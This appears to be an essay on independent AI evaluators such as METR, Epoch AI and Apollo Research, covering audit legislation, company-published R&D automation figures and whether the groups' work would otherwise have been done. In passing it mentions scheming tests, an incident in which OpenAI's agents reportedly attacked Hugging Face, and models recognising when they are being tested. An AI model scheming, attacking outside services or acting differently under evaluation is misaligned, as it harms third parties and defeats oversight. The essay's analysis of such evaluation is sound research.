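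California wrote standards for auditors before deciding whether to require companies to admit them. That order is sensible if the profession is too new for regulators to rely on, but until audits are compulsory, a company that dislikes the standards can decline to be audited.

Bills in Congress would go further. In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

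METR and Apollo plausibly made such rules easier to write. Legislators can hardly require outside evaluators if nobody does the job, and since 2023 the groups had shown that companies would give outsiders access to unreleased models and could withstand the results. But the rules also followed a run of incidents, and lawmakers had proposed tests and audits for AI before any of these groups existed.

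Evaluators are cautious about what such rules could achieve. Alex Mallen, of Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about untested situations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that moving from one model to many interacting agents adds more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. An audit required by law could therefore miss a danger even if the company passed it honestly.

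Lawmakers also worry about who pays the evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who backed both auditor laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine, which can create a conflict of interest. METR doesn't take payment from the companies but still needs their permission, while Apollo needs both. Public accreditation might exclude the worst auditors, but it would not change who hires them unless the state also assigned auditors or paid their fees.

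Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A paper she co-wrote for the Center warns that auditors could become captive to the industry and that rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals. It also notes that the companies' proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may neglect civil rights harms such as discrimination. METR and Apollo also concentrate on catastrophic risks, so rules built around their methods would probably have the same gap.

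## Would companies, governments or universities have done the work anyway?

Companies, universities and at least one well-funded government institute now work on all five of the main questions METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research took up. Others had published on training compute and developer speed before the groups began. The groups' best claim to being irreplaceable is their work on risk inside companies, because the people with the evidence there also had a stake in how it looked.

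No one can observe what would have happened without these groups, so the closest substitute is to look at what others had published when a group took up each question, and who worked on it afterward.

| Question | What companies had published | What governments and academics had published | Who took it up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Epoch AI, 2022) | OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the trend, and the size of some models | Little regular analysis | Lawmakers who wrote compute thresholds into rules, and SemiAnalysis, which sells its data |
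| Agent task length (METR, 2025) | Exam and benchmark scores | Benchmarks scored in percentages | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Developer speed (METR, 2025) | A 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, partly by staff of the companies behind it | Studies that counted lines of code, commits and pull requests | Demirer and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Scheming (Apollo, 2023) | Very little | Mostly theoretical arguments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute |
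| Risk inside companies (METR, 2025) | Safety reports, mostly on models close to release | Almost nothing | Redwood, Apollo and the companies themselves |

### What was missing?

OpenAI's 2018 analysis shows that a company could do Epoch's kind of work and publish it. Five years later, OpenAI would not disclose the compute used to train its own best model, a figure that competitors would have valued by then. No company gains much by counting its rivals' chips for the public either. Investors pay for such data, so somebody would still have counted the chips. Without Epoch, investors would probably know about as much as they do now, but journalists and legislators would know less.

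Two kinds of neglect therefore overlapped here, a trend that hardly anyone studied and figures that companies kept secret.

Developer speed is the weakest example of undone science, meaning research that civil society groups want and nobody does. Economists were already studying it, and Demirer and colleagues would presumably have followed their 100,000 developers whether or not METR existed. But the public lacked a careful trial on real work by somebody with nothing to sell. A company that found its own tool slowed experts by 19% would have had little reason to publish the result.

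Task length looks more like a question that nobody had got round to studying. Academics had built many good benchmarks, including SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, both from Princeton, but the scores were percentages. Turning such scores into hours meant paying professionals to do the tasks, and METR's 2025 paper used 2,529 hours of their work. A university with a large enough grant could have done this without any company's permission, at least for released models.

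Researchers had argued about scheming for years, mostly in theory, before Apollo began building scenarios to test for it. Anthropic soon did similar work, taking part in the 2024 study led by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and running the experiment with the fictional emails in 2025. So Anthropic would probably have studied scheming without Apollo. But it would have been much harder for Anthropic to run the same scenarios on its competitors' unreleased models, as Apollo has done for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

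Companies sometimes do this research already. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so Anthropic already employed people to look for flaws in its argument. But employees can't easily tell the public, as METR did in November 2026, that their employer's published report understates something.

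### The companies' own figures

The strongest evidence that companies would have done some of this work is that they now do a lot of it. In February 2025, five months before METR published its programmer trial, Anthropic released an index of how people use its Claude models at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 37.2% of queries concerned computing and mathematics, mainly software engineering. Claude worked alongside a person in 57% of uses and did the task itself in 43%. Only Anthropic could have produced these figures, because outsiders can't see what its users ask.

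Anthropic's R&D Automation Index followed in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of research work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. After examining Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August and none at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges include the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's own work.

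However, Epoch developed the scale. OpenAI's September report on research acceleration also uses Epoch's list of the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, to sort its agents' work (OpenAI). The main evidence in METR's study of Anthropic came from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI has an internal version too. Frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. When Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often at longer tasks, it linked to METR's paper for comparison.

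Without the groups, the companies would probably have measured something, but each would have invented its own yardstick. OpenAI's latest proposal gives an idea of the difficulty. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^(−average natural log of the probability given to each correct token)

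A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a natural log of −200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are e^2 (about 7.4) and e^2.5 (about 12.2), although they predicted the text equally well.

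Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem and a more basic one. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of that progress came from later training. He still finds the figures very useful, and a METR employee writing in a personal capacity praised OpenAI for the amount of data it had begun to publish. Epoch could not have estimated these figures from outside the company.

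Some of OpenAI's data also bears directly on proposals to slow AI development by restricting one model. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Only OpenAI could have measured these changes.

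Company figures are less useful where a company has an interest in the answer and nobody else can check. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would choose the newest internal model over a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. METR's study of programmers had shown how badly people can judge what such tools do for them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices that OpenAI does not charge itself.

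Anthropic's figure for safety work has a similar weakness. The company said that in one week of July about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work, or 12% of the part that AI agents were using. It called these conservative estimates. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study, so the public has only the company's own figures for a single week.

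Anthropic, though, was ahead of its evaluators on the most alarming question, how much its research had accelerated. According to Mowshowitz, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. He adds that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's study refined an estimate that Anthropic had already disclosed.

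The academic economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have since studied the same question from outside. According to Naam, they found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments while its training runs grow at the old rate.

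The timing of the company reports also matters to whether companies would have done the work anyway. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents Anthropic's September figures as a response to growing public concern, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI published its first report seven weeks after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies may therefore have published mainly because of the incidents and the attention they drew, while the groups contributed by having measures ready for the companies to use.

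A company can also stop publishing at any time. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Until a law requires this, coverage will stay uneven. Google has published its agents' success by task length for only one period, and Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic releases less detail than OpenAI.

### Governments and universities

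The British government was the most likely substitute for the nonprofits. In April 2023, a month before Apollo launched, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. That was roughly seven times what METR received from the Audacious Project eighteen months later. The institute has since measured the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI agents can complete, in hours of expert work, much as METR does for software tasks.

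If METR and Apollo had never existed, the institute would probably have built something like their tests, but it would have taken longer, because the taskforce had to start from nothing and turned to Apollo for a demonstration at its first summit. The institute also faces the same limits inside companies as the nonprofits do, since no British law requires a developer to admit it.

The American experience gives less reason to leave this work to the state. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Trump also revoked Biden's rule on reporting large training runs. That rule would have given officials, though perhaps not the public, the figures that Epoch has to estimate.

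Universities had the longest head start. Stanford's AI Index has published annual reports on the state of AI since 2017, five years before Epoch began, and the two have since worked together on the cost of developing AI. But an annual report mostly collects measurements that others have made, and those go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models now master in months evaluations that were meant to challenge them for years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models reproduced published research in CORE-Bench about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later.

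Keeping a measure useful under these conditions means repeatedly writing new tasks and paying people to attempt them. Academics advance their careers more by creating a new benchmark than by maintaining an old one, which may be why METR and Epoch have an advantage here. Even METR, with far more money than most university groups, struggled to add hard tasks quickly enough.

Anthropic also argues that no public benchmark can show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. If that is right, a university would have needed the same access as METR. Some academics might have got it, but professors who want to publish all their data would have found Anthropic's redactions hard to accept.

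### What the groups leave undone

METR and Apollo leave present harms such as discrimination to other nonprofits, including the AI Now Institute in New York, founded in 2017. The three groups therefore cover these harms less than civil society as a whole does, though senators have lately paid more attention to the harms METR and Apollo measure.

They also leave the study of most of the labour market to others. Little can be inferred about call centres or translators from METR's results for programmers. Anthropic's index covers many more jobs, but it counts conversations, so it cannot show whether an employer hired fewer people. Jack Clark of Anthropic also told Axios that the line between delegating a task and collaborating on it is "subtle", and a company that sells AI has an interest in whether a conversation is classed as one or the other. An outside group that worked the way METR does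 would be useful here.

The gap that should worry the groups most concerns companies that don't let them in. Stanford's report ranks models by Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading developers were close together:

| Developer | Arena rating, March 2026 | In METR's study of risk inside companies, February to March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
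| Anthropic | 1,503 | Yes |
| xAI | 1,495 | No |
| Google | 1,494 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | No |

On this scale, a lead of 22 points means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. By this measure xAI was as much a frontier company as the others, but METR's study left it out and included Meta, which is not among the six. METR may never have asked xAI to take part, or xAI may have declined or withdrawn without public notice. METR has tested downloadable models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it knows much less about how those companies monitor their own agents.

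Reliance on a few funders explains less of this than one might expect. Epoch depends most heavily on a single donor but has the broadest agenda of the three, including energy use and the cost of chips, while METR has a wider range of donors and a narrower focus. Donors also could not have bought METR access to xAI.

Funders probably influence research more by choosing which groups to support than by directing their work. Donors who feared a catastrophe found founders who already shared that fear. A group with an equally good plan for studying AI and wages might have had to look much longer for the same money.

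### How well does "undone science" fit?

The idea fits the groups' origins better than their present position. Frickel and colleagues allow for exceptions to their pattern, and AI is one. Some of the money came from people who had grown rich in technology and worried about where it was going, a worry that several company leaders shared.

*The potentials and limitations of civil society research* is a 2009 article by Hess. In Louisiana, residents did this kind of research with cheap air samplers, whereas METR has an office inside Anthropic. METR says its staff include Tom Cunningham, an economist whose previous job was at OpenAI. Such hires bring knowledge that outsiders would take years to acquire, but they also have friends at the companies METR judges.

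Frickel discussed this kind of overlap in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview published in 2014 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI risk when few others did. He mentioned a theory of "shadow mobilization", meant to help explain how experts and social movements become entangled. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, later joined Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became Epoch's main donor.

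The AI groups have done better than the residents of Norco in two respects. The residents had to use the regulators' laboratory method, whereas AI companies took their scales from a nonprofit. Frickel and colleagues also warn that scientists who complete undone science may lose standing in their field, but METR's president has testified to the Senate and NeurIPS accepted a paper by METR researchers.

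Success of this kind has a danger, as another of the 2009 cases illustrates. Sahra Gibbon interviewed supporters of a large British breast cancer charity who raised money energetically but felt it was not their place to influence the research. One spoke of not "stepping on the toes of the scientists". The charity supported mainstream genetic research, while environmental causes of the disease remained a concern of a marginal part of the movement. The comparison is partly unfair to METR, whose staff are experts and do criticise companies. But a field that builds its agenda around what companies will open up could come to neglect what they keep closed, as well as harms that can be studied without inside access.

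*Undone science and social movements*, a review of such cases, describes scientists who help movements that have identified a risk but failed to persuade policymakers to regulate it. That description fit METR and Apollo fairly well in 2023, but it fits less well now that OpenAI supports a bill to put evaluators inside companies.

The remaining case in the 2009 article raises a harder objection to evaluation itself. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and a US-Canadian advisory commission wanted to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. The chemical industry answered that regulators should test each chlorinated substance separately. There were tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and they mixed unpredictably, so the critics thought the testing could never be finished. Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable" and argue that asking for more of it helped preserve a system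 that allowed each chemical until somebody proved it harmful.

AI companies likewise release new models faster than METR can test them, and each reassuring evaluation makes it easier to keep the rule that a model may go ahead unless somebody finds a problem. The comparison is weaker on numbers, because there are dozens of frontier models rather than tens of thousands, but stronger on method, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo is trying to shift the burden of proof to the companies with its four claims about training and internal use, but OpenAI has not promised to stop if the evidence falls short.
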